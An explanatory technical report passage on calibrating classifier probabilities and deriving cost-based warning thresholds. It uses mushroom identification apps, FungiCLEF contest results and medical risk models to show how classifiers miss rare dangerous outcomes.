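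Matrix scaling did worst with many categories because it has too many adjustable numbers to fit reliably. For 100 categories it has 10,100, and there were only 5,000 held-out photographs to fit them. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) added penalties that keep these numbers small unless the data support larger ones. Their version later ranked first on average for tasks with more than two categories in CalArena, the same researchers' benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments.

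Berta and colleagues rank methods in CalArena by the Brier score rather than the ECE, because a method can lower the ECE by discarding information, in the extreme by giving every case the base rate. Binning methods did well on ECE but often had worse Brier scores than smooth curves. For two categories, the best methods on average were Platt scaling on logits, beta calibration and a similar curve with a quadratic term. Applying Platt scaling directly to probabilities, as the software library scikit-learn does, made classical models for tabular data worse.

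The benefit of recalibration also depended on the classifier. Uncorrected scores beat fewer than 20% of the competing methods on two-category image tasks, but about half with classical models on tabular data. Even the best correction beat only about 60% with those classical models, so recalibration made little consistent difference for them.

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) likewise found mixed results from recalibrating 21 kinds of classifier on tabular data. Beta calibration lowered the log loss by 13.7% on average and improved it in 67% of the tests. Platt scaling lowered it by 9.75% on average but improved it in only half of the tests, and isotonic regression raised it slightly. Some of the strongest models, including the boosted-tree program CatBoost, usually did better without recalibration. This may be partly because the recalibrated models were trained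 on fewer cases, since the cases held out for recalibration were taken from the training data.

### Effects on accuracy and ranking

Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged because it never changes the classifier's answer. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property for every possible input. Matrix scaling, for instance, can correct errors that a single temperature can't, but it may also turn right answers into wrong ones. Binning each category separately carries the same risk, and Guo and colleagues saw it lower accuracy.

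Temperature scaling also preserves the ranking of cases by risk, and therefore the AUC, when there are two categories, but it can change the ranking when there are three or more. Suppose one mushroom has scores of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for edible, inedible and poisonous, and another has 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The second has the higher score for poisonous. At a temperature of 2, the scores for poisonous become 0.160 and 0.152, so the first mushroom now looks more dangerous. The effect can be negligible in practice: *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) reports that temperature scaling left the average AUC of three networks for cervical cell images unchanged to four decimal places.

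Platt scaling keeps the order of cases as long as its slope *a* is positive, though it can move cases across a fixed threshold. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but it gives some cases the same probability. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that these effects were small. Average AUC fell by less than one percentage point with every method except beta calibration, which raised it by 0.062%. The largest average gain in accuracy was 0.008%.

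### When few held-out cases are dangerous

Small probabilities are the hardest to correct, because few dangerous cases have low scores. Suppose a hospital holds out 5,000 cases, of which 50 are dangerous and 4,000 have very low scores. If 4 of the 4,000 low-scoring cases are dangerous, their estimated risk is 0.1%, but the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.26%. Adding more harmless cases with higher scores would not narrow that range.

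Isotonic regression makes this worse. If the 300 lowest-scoring cases are all harmless, it gives every later case in that range a risk of exactly 0. But if the true risk were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 300 were harmless. A single dangerous case with a predicted risk of 0 makes the log loss infinite.

Developers often replace 0 with a small number, as Silva Filho and colleagues note. The choice of number is arbitrary, and the stated risk is a thousand times higher with 0.001 than with 0.000001. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) suggests merging the outermost step with its neighbour, which at least bases the number on observed cases.

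In *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (2015), Vovk, Petej and Fedorova developed a method that shows how uncertain a probability estimate is. Their Venn–Abers predictor adds the new case to the held-out cases and runs isotonic regression twice, once as if the new case were harmless and once as if it were dangerous. The two runs give a lower and an upper probability. For a new case that scores below the 300 harmless ones, these would be 0 and 1/301, or about 0.3%. If the held-out and new cases come from the same population, one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell in advance which one. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that Venn–Abers predictors reduced log loss by 14.2% on average, the most of any method they tested, and caused fewer extreme failures than the others.

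Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, measured how often recalibration produces dangerously confident errors. Their calibrated size ratio counts each wrong answer in proportion to how unlikely its confidence made it:

ratio = (1/N) × the sum of 1 / (1 − confidence) over all wrong answers

The ratio is about 1 for calibrated scores, because answers with 0.99 confidence are wrong once in 100 times and each such error counts as 100. A single wrong answer with 0.9999 confidence among 1,000 answers adds 10 to the ratio, but at most 0.001 to the ECE. The researchers trained boosted trees on 15 data sets and called the scores risky if the ratio was more than one standard deviation above 1.

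| Scores | Risky data sets | More than three standard deviations above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| After isotonic regression | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| After Platt scaling | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

In simulations, perfectly calibrated scores crossed the lower limit about 10% of the time, so the result for Platt scaling is not far from what chance would produce, but the result for isotonic regression is far from it. Martin-Maroto and colleagues attribute the isotonic regression result to the outermost steps, where the method assigns exactly 0 or 1. The experiment covers only one kind of classifier, but the cause they describe doesn't depend on the classifier.

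Temperature scaling avoids these steps but can correct scores for rare dangers poorly, because it applies one temperature to every category and the common cases largely determine that temperature. In a three-category example, Silva Filho and colleagues found that one temperature improved some scores and worsened others because the categories needed different corrections.

A very low temperature can reduce a small predicted risk to almost zero. In the cervical cell study, two of the three networks reached a temperature of 0.25, the lowest value the researchers allowed. In a two-category task, that temperature would turn a predicted risk of 10% into 0.015%, because it raises the odds of 1 to 9 to the fourth power. The study links the low temperatures to training that showed rare categories more often than they occur. The small number of errors may also have contributed, since accuracy was above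 99% in most of the study's tests.

Mattei and Loureiro explain that if the classifier gets every held-out case right, lowering the temperature always lowers the log loss, so the best temperature is zero and every answer gets a confidence of 1. Even a classifier that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 cases. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or smoothing the fit. Forbidding temperatures below 1 guards against false certainty, but it rules out correcting an underconfident network such as ConvNeXt.

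Fitting a separate correction for each category requires enough cases of that category. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) tests this on recordings with many rare species, using the first ten minutes of each data set to fit the corrections. Correcting each species separately often improved the scores most but sometimes made them worse. The expected calibration error (ECE) is unstable for species with few recordings, so it's hard to tell which species benefited.

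Some developers change the mix of training cases to help the classifier learn a rare category, but this distorts its scores. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) finds that when developers discard common cases, a formula that adjusts for the changed base rate can correct the distortion. The formula doesn't work for SMOTE, which adds artificial rare cases. In that case, only recalibration on data reliably corrects the scores.

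### When people disagree about the right answer

All of these methods treat the label of a held-out case as the truth, though it is often only a majority vote. If 60 of 100 people choose one category for an ambiguous sentence, the label records that category and drops the other 40 votes. A classifier that always predicts the majority category can assign every answer a confidence of 1 and still count as calibrated, even if four in ten people disagree with each answer.

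Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured the effect on photographs with about 51 human judgements each and sentence pairs with 100 each. People judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the shares of human votes, then compared the probabilities each produced with the human votes on other cases.

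The temperature from single labels gave a worse Brier score than the temperature that matched the votes in all nine combinations of model and data. The difference averaged 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for sentences, with a range from 0.002 to 0.134. For sentences, the temperature that matched the votes was roughly two to three and a half times as high as the one from single labels. Isotonic regression showed the same pattern.

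The direction of the difference is unsurprising, since Dogah fitted the second temperature using the same kind of target and the same measure as the test. The size of the difference is more informative, although the largest differences come from sentences on which the models were right only 50% to 53% of the time. Whether human votes are the right target depends on whether a test can settle the question. If a biopsy can show whether a tumour is malignant, the probability should be based on biopsy results, even if 30% of doctors guessed wrong from the image. If no such test exists, the share of experts who see danger may be the best information available.

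### When underestimates cost more

Ordinary recalibration treats an estimate that is 10 percentage points too low the same as one that is 10 points too high. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* weights them differently. In its cancer example, underestimating the risk carries five times the penalty of overestimating it, so the penalty for stating 70% is 0.1 when the true rate is 60% and 0.5 when it is 80%. The expected calibration cost averages these penalties over bins in the same way that the ECE averages unweighted errors. For 100 hypothetical patients, the ECE is 0.0675 and the expected calibration cost is 0.1275. The cost is higher because the risk is underestimated for one group of ten patients, who have a stated risk of 45% and a true rate of 60%.

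One approach is to choose the temperature, or Platt's two parameters, to minimise a loss that penalises underestimates of risk more than overestimates. Another method, MetaCal, trains 100 classifiers on random resamples of the training data and ranks their risk estimates for each case from lowest to highest. If underestimates are penalised five times as heavily as overestimates, it selects about the 83rd estimate, and a final model learns to predict the selected values. If the true risk were known, reporting it would minimise the loss. MetaCal chooses an estimate above the median only because the risk is uncertain, and that estimate is further above the median when the classifiers disagree more.

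On breast cancer data with a decision tree, MetaCal reduced the average cost from 0.082 to 0.058, while isotonic regression raised it to 0.156. Isotonic regression produced a higher average cost than no correction on all five data sets in that experiment. However, the study describes a separate fitting set only for Platt and temperature scaling. If the isotonic curve was fitted to the tree's own training cases, overfitting would explain much of its failure. With random forests, which average many trees, isotonic regression beat no correction on three of the five data sets. MetaCal beat it on four but doubled the cost on the fifth, which covered credit card defaults.

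Scores skewed towards danger are no longer plain probabilities. If a hospital also lowers its warning threshold because missed cancers are harmful, it counts the same harm twice. Keeping the probabilities neutral and accounting for harm only in the threshold avoids this, and it lets two hospitals with different priorities use the same scores.

### Changes during training

Developers can also try to prevent miscalibration while they train a network, either by softening the labels (label smoothing) or by using focal loss, which multiplies the log loss of each case by a factor that shrinks as the score p of the true category rises:

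focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p

In focal loss with γ = 2, a case whose true category already scores 0.95 contributes only 1/400 of its ordinary log loss, so raising that score to 0.99 lowers the loss very little.

Label smoothing and focal loss can both reduce overconfidence, but they distort small risks. With two categories and a smoothing strength of 0.05, a network minimises its training loss by giving a true risk of 0.1% a score of about 2.6% and a true risk of 1% a score of about 3.5%, so a tenfold difference in risk becomes a difference of about a third in the scores. With focal loss at γ = 2, the best scores for true risks of 1% and 10% are about 15% and 31%. Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, and a network that minimised it perfectly would overstate rare dangers.

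In *h-calibration*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) review many such techniques, along with averaging several networks, and list studies that found no benefit. The techniques require retraining and often produce networks that are less accurate than those trained only to classify well. The distorted scores may still rank patients correctly and need only a final recalibration, so a developer who uses label smoothing or focal loss still needs held-out cases for that step.

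## Why do classifiers pass over rare but dangerous outcomes?

Recalibration can make a classifier's scores trustworthy, but the classifier can still fail to report a danger whose probability it has estimated correctly. Four separate faults cause classifiers to pass over rare dangers. The system may show only the category it ranks first. Rare cases may have had little influence on its training. The training data may have held too few examples of the dangerous class for the classifier to learn what it looks like. The developers may have judged the classifier by averages in which rare cases hardly count. Apps that identify mushrooms from photographs are a good case for studying these faults, because some people eat the mushrooms after the apps identify them.

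### Tests of mushroom identification

*A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (Hodgson et al., 2023) tested three phone apps on photographs of 78 specimens that the poisons information centre and the botanic gardens of Victoria, Australia, had received in 2020 and 2021. An expert mycologist confirmed the species, and three researchers ran each app independently. The table gives the share of specimens that each app identified correctly.

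| App | All specimens | Poisonous species | Death caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

Death caps can cause irreversible organ failure, and even the app that recognised them most often missed a third of them. The study's estimates are too uncertain to show which app is safest. The 95% confidence interval for Picture Mushroom's overall accuracy, for example, runs from 0 to 100%. Some errors in the table also aren't dangerous, such as mistaking a death cap for another poisonous species, because that answer wouldn't encourage anyone to eat the mushroom.

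In a newer test, the company Quesma counted the dangerous errors separately. It gave general-purpose AI models from 2026 a set of 1,040 mushroom photographs from a Danish citizen science project, about 20 for each species, and asked for the five most likely species. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash were the most accurate, with 64% and 61% of first guesses right, but they mistook about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms for edible species. Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller model, mistook more than a third. Muse Spark 1.2 made few dangerous errors only because it often declined to guess.

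The South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* describes an *npj Science of Food* study of 12 identification tools. On more than 100 photographs of almost 60 species, the best tool was wrong nearly one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. Accuracy fell sharply when undergrowth hid part of the mushroom, the light was poor, or the mushroom was young or already cleaned for cooking.

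Some of these errors have harmed people. In July 2026, a family of three in Guizhou, China, cooked wild mushrooms that an AI tool had identified as non-toxic, and all three fell ill, according to a report by the state broadcaster CCTV (张, 2026, *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*). *Mushrooming Risk*, by the US consumer organisation Public Citizen, describes people who needed hospital treatment after similar mistakes.

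It is unclear how often this happens. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, reports that French specialists suspect AI identification is behind a jump in poisonings in autumn 2026. The region of Nouvelle-Aquitaine alone had 211 cases in October, according to Leduc (2026) in *Cueillette de champignons*. That article's headline presents AI as the established cause, but a rise in cases can't establish this, since a good mushroom season also leads to more poisonings. The medical review *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* warns that apps can also falsely reassure people who have already eaten a poisonous mushroom, and so delay treatment.

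Snake identification has the same problem. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms to Support the Prevention and Management*, a review of digital tools for snakebite, tested one app on 24 photographs. The app identified 2 snakes correctly, found no snake in 5 photographs, named the wrong venomous species in 7 and classed the snake as nonvenomous in 10.

### A danger below first place

According to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times, a mushroom app ranks possible species by probability but displays only one name. Experts in the CCTV report say the software first finds the species that looks most similar and only then looks up whether that species is poisonous.

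Choosing the most likely species first and only then checking whether it is poisonous can hide even a large risk. Suppose an app gives an edible species a score of 0.40 and three poisonous lookalikes 0.20 each. It displays the edible name and the word "non-toxic", although the chance of poison is 60% by its own scores. Adding up the scores of all poisonous species before choosing an answer would prevent this mistake. Showing a longer list of candidates helps only if the dangerous species is on it, and a list built to contain the right answer for 95% of all photographs can still omit a rare species every time it is photographed.

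Adding up the scores isn't enough when danger is rare. With two categories, the dangerous one ranks first only if its probability exceeds 50%. If the base rate is 1%, a patient with 20 times the average risk has a 20% chance of being in the dangerous category, so "harmless" is still the more likely answer.

In simulations for *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained logistic regression models to predict an outcome that occurred in 1% of cases. The measurements were informative enough that a model using the true risks would have had an AUC of about 0.75. Yet with a cut-off of 0.5, the trained models' median sensitivity was 0%, meaning that at least half of them missed every case in which the outcome occurred. Lowering the cut-off would remedy this without a better classifier.

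### Little weight and few examples

The log loss is an average over all training cases, so a category's influence on training depends on how many cases it has. Suppose 5 of 10,000 training photographs show a deadly species and 1,000 show a common edible one. Raising the score of the true category from 0.1 to 0.9 on all five deadly photographs lowers the mean log loss by 0.0011. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 on all the common photographs lowers the loss by the same amount, even though this change hardly matters and the first could save lives.

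The loss also doesn't account for harm. Mistaking a deadly webcap for a chanterelle adds the same loss as mistaking one edible bolete for another, if the classifier gives the correct species the same probability in both cases. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, neither point would affect the probabilities, because the log loss is a proper scoring rule. But real networks have limited data and training time, and improvements that reduce the loss only slightly come last.

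Developers can give rare cases more weight in training, but this doesn't make up for a lack of examples. If the five photographs of the deadly species count a hundredfold, a network may memorise them, and it still learns nothing about specimens of another age or colour. *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning* (Chiu, Heil and colleagues, 2024) describes the data for FungiCLEF, a yearly contest in identifying fungi. The 2024 training set had 356,770 images of 1,604 species, with 1,913 images of the most common species and about 30 of the rarest.

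The 2025 contest concentrated on rare species, with only one to four training observations each. *Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification* (Traore, Hervet and Couturier, 2025) describes a method that uses a network other developers had pretrained on images of living things. The method averages the network's numerical summaries of each species' photographs and compares each new photograph with those averages. On the contest's private test set, the right species was among the five closest matches for 55% of observations, compared with 27% for the organisers' version of the method. Further training later improved this result, but a forager gets little protection from a method whose first five guesses leave out the right species almost half the time.

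An error isn't dangerous just because it is rare, as the Quesma results for single species show. The table pools the answers of all the models tested.

| Species | Correct | Mistaken for an edible species |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal dapperling (deadly) | 5% | 32% |
| Fool's funnel (deadly) | 30% | 49% |
| Death cap (deadly) | 46% | 17% |
| Hornbeam bolete (edible) | 9% | 73% |
| Parasol mushroom (edible) | 82% | 10% |

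The models recognised the hornbeam bolete almost as rarely as the fatal dapperling, but they usually misidentified it as another edible bolete. A score that gives every species equal weight would penalise these two failures by similar amounts.

### Averages that hide the failure

Suppose 50 of 10,000 cases are dangerous and a classifier assigns every case a risk of 0%. Its stated risk differs from the observed frequency by half a percentage point, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.005. It is right in 99.5% of cases but misses all 50 dangerous ones. Two other hypothetical classifiers have the same accuracy if each one's top-ranked category counts as its answer.

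| Stated risk | Dangerous cases caught at a threshold of 10% | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every case | 0 of 50 | 0.005 | infinite |
| 0.5% for every case | 0 of 50 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 30% for 200 cases, 0.5% for the rest | 40 of 50 | 0.006 | 0.021 |

The third classifier is the only useful one, but it has the worst ECE of the three. It overstates the risk somewhat, since 40 of the 200 cases that it gives a risk of 30% are dangerous. Log loss and the miss rate both rank the classifiers correctly. The miss rate is 100% for the first two and 20% for the third.

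The organisers of FungiCLEF 2024 dealt with this by scoring confusion between poisonous and edible species separately and adding that penalty to the ordinary error rate. Chiu and colleagues list results on the public test set, including their weak contest entry and the better one they submitted afterwards.

| Entry | Accuracy | Poison penalty | Error rate plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 70.8% | 0.070 | 0.362 |
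| Second place | 76.1% | 0.168 | 0.408 |
| Chiu and colleagues, after the contest | 79.0% | 0.165 | 0.375 |
| Chiu and colleagues, during the contest | 60.5% | 1.649 | 2.044 |
| Baseline network | 50.7% | 0.660 | 1.153 |

In two comparisons, choosing the more accurate system would have meant choosing the more dangerous one. The winning entry was less accurate than the runner-up but had less than half its poison penalty. Near the bottom of the table, the team's first entry identified more fungi correctly than the baseline, but its penalty was two and a half times as high.

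Common ways of improving accuracy can have the same effect. When Chiu and colleagues averaged two networks, accuracy on their own test images rose from 75.0% for the most accurate single network to 78.0%, but the poison penalty rose from 0.322 to 0.385. They also tried training their network to predict toxicity as well as species. Accuracy hardly changed (68.9%, compared with 69.1%), and they decided that predicting toxicity wasn't worth the added complexity. They compared only accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether predicting toxicity would have prevented dangerous confusions.

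A separate score also shows the remaining danger. The 2023 winner had confusion rates of 5.31% for poisonous species and 2.05% for edible ones, so it made the more dangerous kind of error more often. In 2025 the organisers ranked entries only by how often the right species was among the first five guesses, which again treats all species alike.

### Rebalancing the training data

When one class is rare, developers often change the training data until both classes are the same size. Undersampling discards common cases at random, and oversampling repeats rare ones. SMOTE creates artificial rare cases whose measurements fall between those of a real rare case and one of its nearest rare neighbours.

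Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested all three rebalancing methods on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. Their logistic regression models used age, tumour size and the number of small growths on the tumour's inner surface. The rebalanced models were no better at ranking the women by risk (the AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without rebalancing), and they strongly overstated the risk of cancer.

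Rebalancing helped the models find more malignant tumours but distorted their probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.5, the original models found about 30% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones, while the rebalanced models found about 70% and cleared about three quarters. The original models achieved much the same results, with their probabilities intact, when the researchers lowered the cut-off to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. If doctors referred women for specialist surgery at a stated risk of 30% or more, relying on the rebalanced models would have been worse than referring nobody, once unnecessary referrals were weighed against cancers found.

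The simulations covered 24 combinations of sample size, number of measurements and base rate, with 2,000 runs of each. Rebalancing never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered it, particularly when the outcome was rare. With 2,500 training cases and a base rate of 1%, undersampling leaves only about 25 dangerous cases and 25 harmless ones.

These results apply to logistic regression, and van den Goorbergh and colleagues say that other algorithms need their own tests. Later work is more favourable to resampling. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* (Miguel-Medina, Góngora Alonso and colleagues, 2026) cites Yang and colleagues, who detected deaths after surgery better by combining several resampling methods while keeping the added cases varied. It also cites Welvaars and colleagues, who found that resampling could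 improve the apparent ranking of some machine learning models but often made them predict too many events.

FungiCLEF offers some support for giving rare classes more weight in a neural network with many categories. When Chiu and colleagues added class weighting, accuracy on their validation images rose from 49.3% to 65.5%. But the training and validation images had different mixes of species, so part of the gain may come from a closer match between the two mixes rather than better recognition of rare fungi.

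The two sides disagree more about ranking than about probabilities. Resampling may improve the ranking for some algorithms, and a developer can check this by comparing the AUC with and without it. If the AUC doesn't improve, lowering the threshold gives the same benefit with less work. If it does, the developer still needs to correct the scores before anyone uses them as risk estimates.

### Correcting for the base rate

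The main distortion from rebalancing is easy to calculate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is dangerous equal the odds before anything is known about it, multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio states how many times as common such a case is among dangerous cases as among harmless ones. Discarding harmless cases at random changes the first factor but leaves the second alone. A developer can therefore undo the change:

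corrected odds = odds from the score × (prior odds in use / prior odds in training)

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of patients with and without a dangerous disease gives a new patient a score of 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds in training were 1 to 1, but if 1% of patients in the hospital have the disease, the prior odds there are 1 to 99. The corrected odds are 4 × 1/99, or 0.040, so the probability that the patient has the disease is 0.040 / 1.040, or about 4%.

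The formula also explains why lowering the cut-off worked as well as rebalancing. A score of 0.5 from a model trained on balanced data always corresponds to a corrected probability equal to the base rate. A cut-off of 0.5 on the balanced model therefore selects roughly the same patients as a cut-off at the base rate on the original model.

On the logit scale, the correction subtracts a constant, which is ln 99, or about 4.6, for a base rate of 1%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the average overstatement in their simulations on the same scale, and their measurements matched the formula closely.

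| Base rate | Overstatement that the formula predicts | Median overstatement in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 4.5 or more |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.1 or more |
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.7 or more |

Adding one constant, fitted to the original, unbalanced data, to every logit almost eliminated the average overstatement. SMOTE also pushed the probabilities too far towards 0 and 1, an error that adding a constant cannot remove.

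Weighting the loss inflates the predicted risk of the rare outcome, as resampling does. Miguel-Medina and colleagues predicted deaths after heart surgery, which occurred in 8% of their 325 patients. To avoid distorting the data, they weighted each death 11.5 times as heavily as each survival instead of using SMOTE. A model that minimises a log loss with these weights gives a score of 50% to a patient whose true risk is 8%. Dividing the predicted odds by 11.5 restores the 8%.

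For more than two categories, the developer multiplies each category's score by the ratio of its share in use to its share in training, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Either version needs a reasonable estimate of the base rate. If 3% of the hospital's patients have the disease rather than 1%, the score of 80% corresponds to about 11%.

The correction also assumes that each category looks the same in training as in use, which may not be true for foraging. People tend to photograph mushrooms they hope to eat, so the poisonous ones they photograph are mostly lookalikes of edible species. A naturalists' collection contains many poisonous mushrooms that nobody would mistake for food. Knowing how many of the foragers' mushrooms are poisonous wouldn't be enough to correct the scores, because the poisonous ones are also harder to recognise. The developer would need to recalibrate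 on foragers' photographs.

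## At what probability should a system warn?

Whether to warn depends on both the probability of danger and how much harm each possible mistake would do, so even a perfectly calibrated probability isn't enough to decide. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains how to derive a warning threshold from the costs. The system should choose the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the average of the action's possible costs, each weighted by its probability.

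### The cost matrix

A system can warn or stay silent, and the case can be dangerous or harmless. The cost matrix lists how bad each of the four outcomes is.

| | Harmless case | Dangerous case |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | c00 | c01 |
| Warning | c10 | c11 |

The first digit is the system's choice (1 for a warning) and the second is the truth (1 for danger). So c10 is the cost of a false alarm, c01 the cost of a miss, c00 the cost of correct silence and c11 the cost of a correct warning. The costs can be measured in money, time or severity of illness, as long as all four use the same unit. Elkan also requires each error to cost more than the correct choice for the same case. If a false alarm cost less than correct silence, the system should warn every time.

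If p is the probability that the case is dangerous, the two choices have these expected costs:

warning: (1 − p) × c10 + p × c11

silence: (1 − p) × c00 + p × c01

Warning is at least as good as silence when the first sum is no larger than the second. Moving the terms for harmless cases to one side and those for dangerous cases to the other gives

(1 − p) × (c10 − c00) ≤ p × (c01 − c11)

The two sides are equal when p is at the threshold p*:

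p* = (c10 − c00) / (c10 − c00 + c01 − c11)

If correct decisions have zero cost, the warning threshold reduces to c10 / (c10 + c01), where c10 is the cost of a false alarm and c01 is the cost of a missed case. When the two costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5, the default in most software. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because a calibrated probability already accounts for it.

In medicine, some harm usually remains even after a correct warning, because treatment has side effects and doesn't always work. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten but causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If a heart attack and the side effect each count as 1 unit of harm, then c00 is 0, c10 is 0.01, c01 is 1 and c11 is 0.91 (0.90 for the heart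 attacks that still happen, plus 0.01 for the side effect). The threshold is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09), or 10%. A drug that prevented two heart attacks in ten would lower the threshold to 5%.

All four costs must also be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises the cost matrix that came with a public data set of German loan applications. In that matrix, lending to someone who defaults costs the bank 5, refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1, and a correct decision costs 0. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant is, so its cost can't be 0 for one applicant and 1 for another. In a consistent matrix, every refusal costs 0, a loan to a good customer costs −1 (a profit) and a loan to a defaulter costs 5.

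Both matrices give a threshold of 1/6, because the formula uses only the difference between the two choices for the same kind of customer. The flawed matrix still misstates the bank's total gains. A bank that counted the lost profit twice, as a cost of refusing and as a gain from lending, would get the threshold wrong as well, at 2/7 instead of 1/6.

### The death cap

A forager who relies on a classifier discards a mushroom if the classifier warns and eats it otherwise. If eating a death cap is 1,000 times as bad as discarding an edible mushroom, and correct choices do no harm, the classifier should warn when the probability of a death cap exceeds 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%.

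If a mushroom has a 4% chance of being a death cap, eating it has an expected loss of 0.04 × 1,000, or 40, while discarding it has an expected loss of 0.96 × 1, or 0.96. The app should warn even though the mushroom is 96% likely to be edible, and it should still warn at a risk of 0.2%. Elkan similarly argues that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The organisers of the FungiCLEF contest weighted calling a poisonous species edible 100 times as heavily as the reverse. Under the 2024 rules, published by ImageCLEF, the first error adds 100 points and the second adds 1, and the poison penalty is the average per case. A program that ignored the photographs and called every fungus poisonous could never have a penalty above 1. The first entry by Chiu and colleagues had a penalty of 1.649, so it did worse on this measure than such a program would.

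With a cost ratio of 100, the threshold is 1 / 101, or about 1%. Tan, Li and colleagues, who came third in the contest, merged all 49 poisonous species into one category and called a photograph poisonous whenever that category's score exceeded a threshold (*Say No to the Poisonous Fungi*, 2024). They tried several thresholds on the validation images.

| Threshold | Poison penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.258 |
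| 0.10 | 0.204 |
| 0.05 | 0.184 |
| 0.01 | 0.123 |

The lowest threshold cut the penalty to 0.123, from 0.287 with no threshold, and raised the overall error rate only from 38.1% to 39.5%. It was the best threshold in the table and matches the formula, but the team reported no results for lower ones. They had also trained the network with a loss that heavily penalised missed poison, so its scores may not be plain probabilities. The experiment is good evidence for a low threshold, but not for exactly 1%.

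Instead of using a low threshold, a developer could also rebalance the training data and keep a cut-off of 0.5. If correct choices carry no penalty, Elkan's formula multiplies the number of harmless training cases by c10 / c01, the penalty for a false alarm divided by the penalty for a missed danger. At the death cap's ratio, only about 283 of the 2024 contest's 282,961 training photographs of non-poisonous species would remain. Elkan recommends lowering the threshold instead.

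### Several categories

With more than two categories, the system computes an expected cost for each possible action and takes the action with the lowest:

expected cost of action a = Σₖ pₖ × C(a, k)

Here pₖ is the probability of category k, and C(a, k) is the cost of taking action a when k is the true category. The table applies this to a mushroom that might be edible, cause a stomach upset or be deadly.

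| | Edible | Stomach upset | Deadly | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9694 | 0.03 | 0.0006 | |
| Cost of eating | 0 | 20 | 1,000 | 1.20 |
| Cost of discarding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |

If stomach upset were the only danger, the threshold would be 1/21, or 4.8%, and the 3% risk would fall below it. The 0.06% risk of death is also below its own threshold of 0.1%. But discarding the mushroom still has the lower expected loss, because the two risks add up. An app that compared each dangerous category with a separate threshold would wrongly give no warning.

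### Why small errors matter at low thresholds

A wrong decision costs more the further the true risk p is from the threshold:

extra cost = (c10 − c00 + c01 − c11) × |p − p*|

The multiplier in brackets is 2 when both errors have a loss of 1, and 1,001 for the death cap. If an app understates a true risk of 0.55% by half a percentage point, it reports 0.05% and doesn't warn the user. Eating the mushroom has an expected loss of 5.5, compared with 0.99 for discarding it, so the app's error adds 4.5 to the expected loss per mushroom. With equal losses, reporting a true risk of 50.25% as 49.75% also reverses the decision, but adds only 0.005.

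This error barely affects overall measures. If the app made it on every mushroom in a test, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be 0.005, which most evaluators would consider excellent. The Brier score would rise from 0.005470 to 0.005495. The log loss would rise more, from 0.034 to 0.042, but if the error affected only 5% of the test mushrooms, the log loss would rise by 0.0004.

Confirming with 95% confidence that a low-scoring group's risk is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases, all of them harmless, compared with about 300 to confirm that it is below 1%.

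Developers who don't trust their classifier's probabilities can instead search for the threshold with the lowest total cost on held-out cases. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* does this for boosted trees on the German loan data. The guide gives the theoretical threshold as 1/5, the ratio of the two costs, but Elkan's formula gives 1/6. The search returned 0.02, and the total cost on 250 test applicants was 134 at that threshold, compared with 232 at the default of 0.5. The gap between 0.02 and 1/6 suggests that the trees gave many risky applicants scores that were far too low. A second search, on the classifier's training cases, returned 0.28, which the guide attributes to overfitting.

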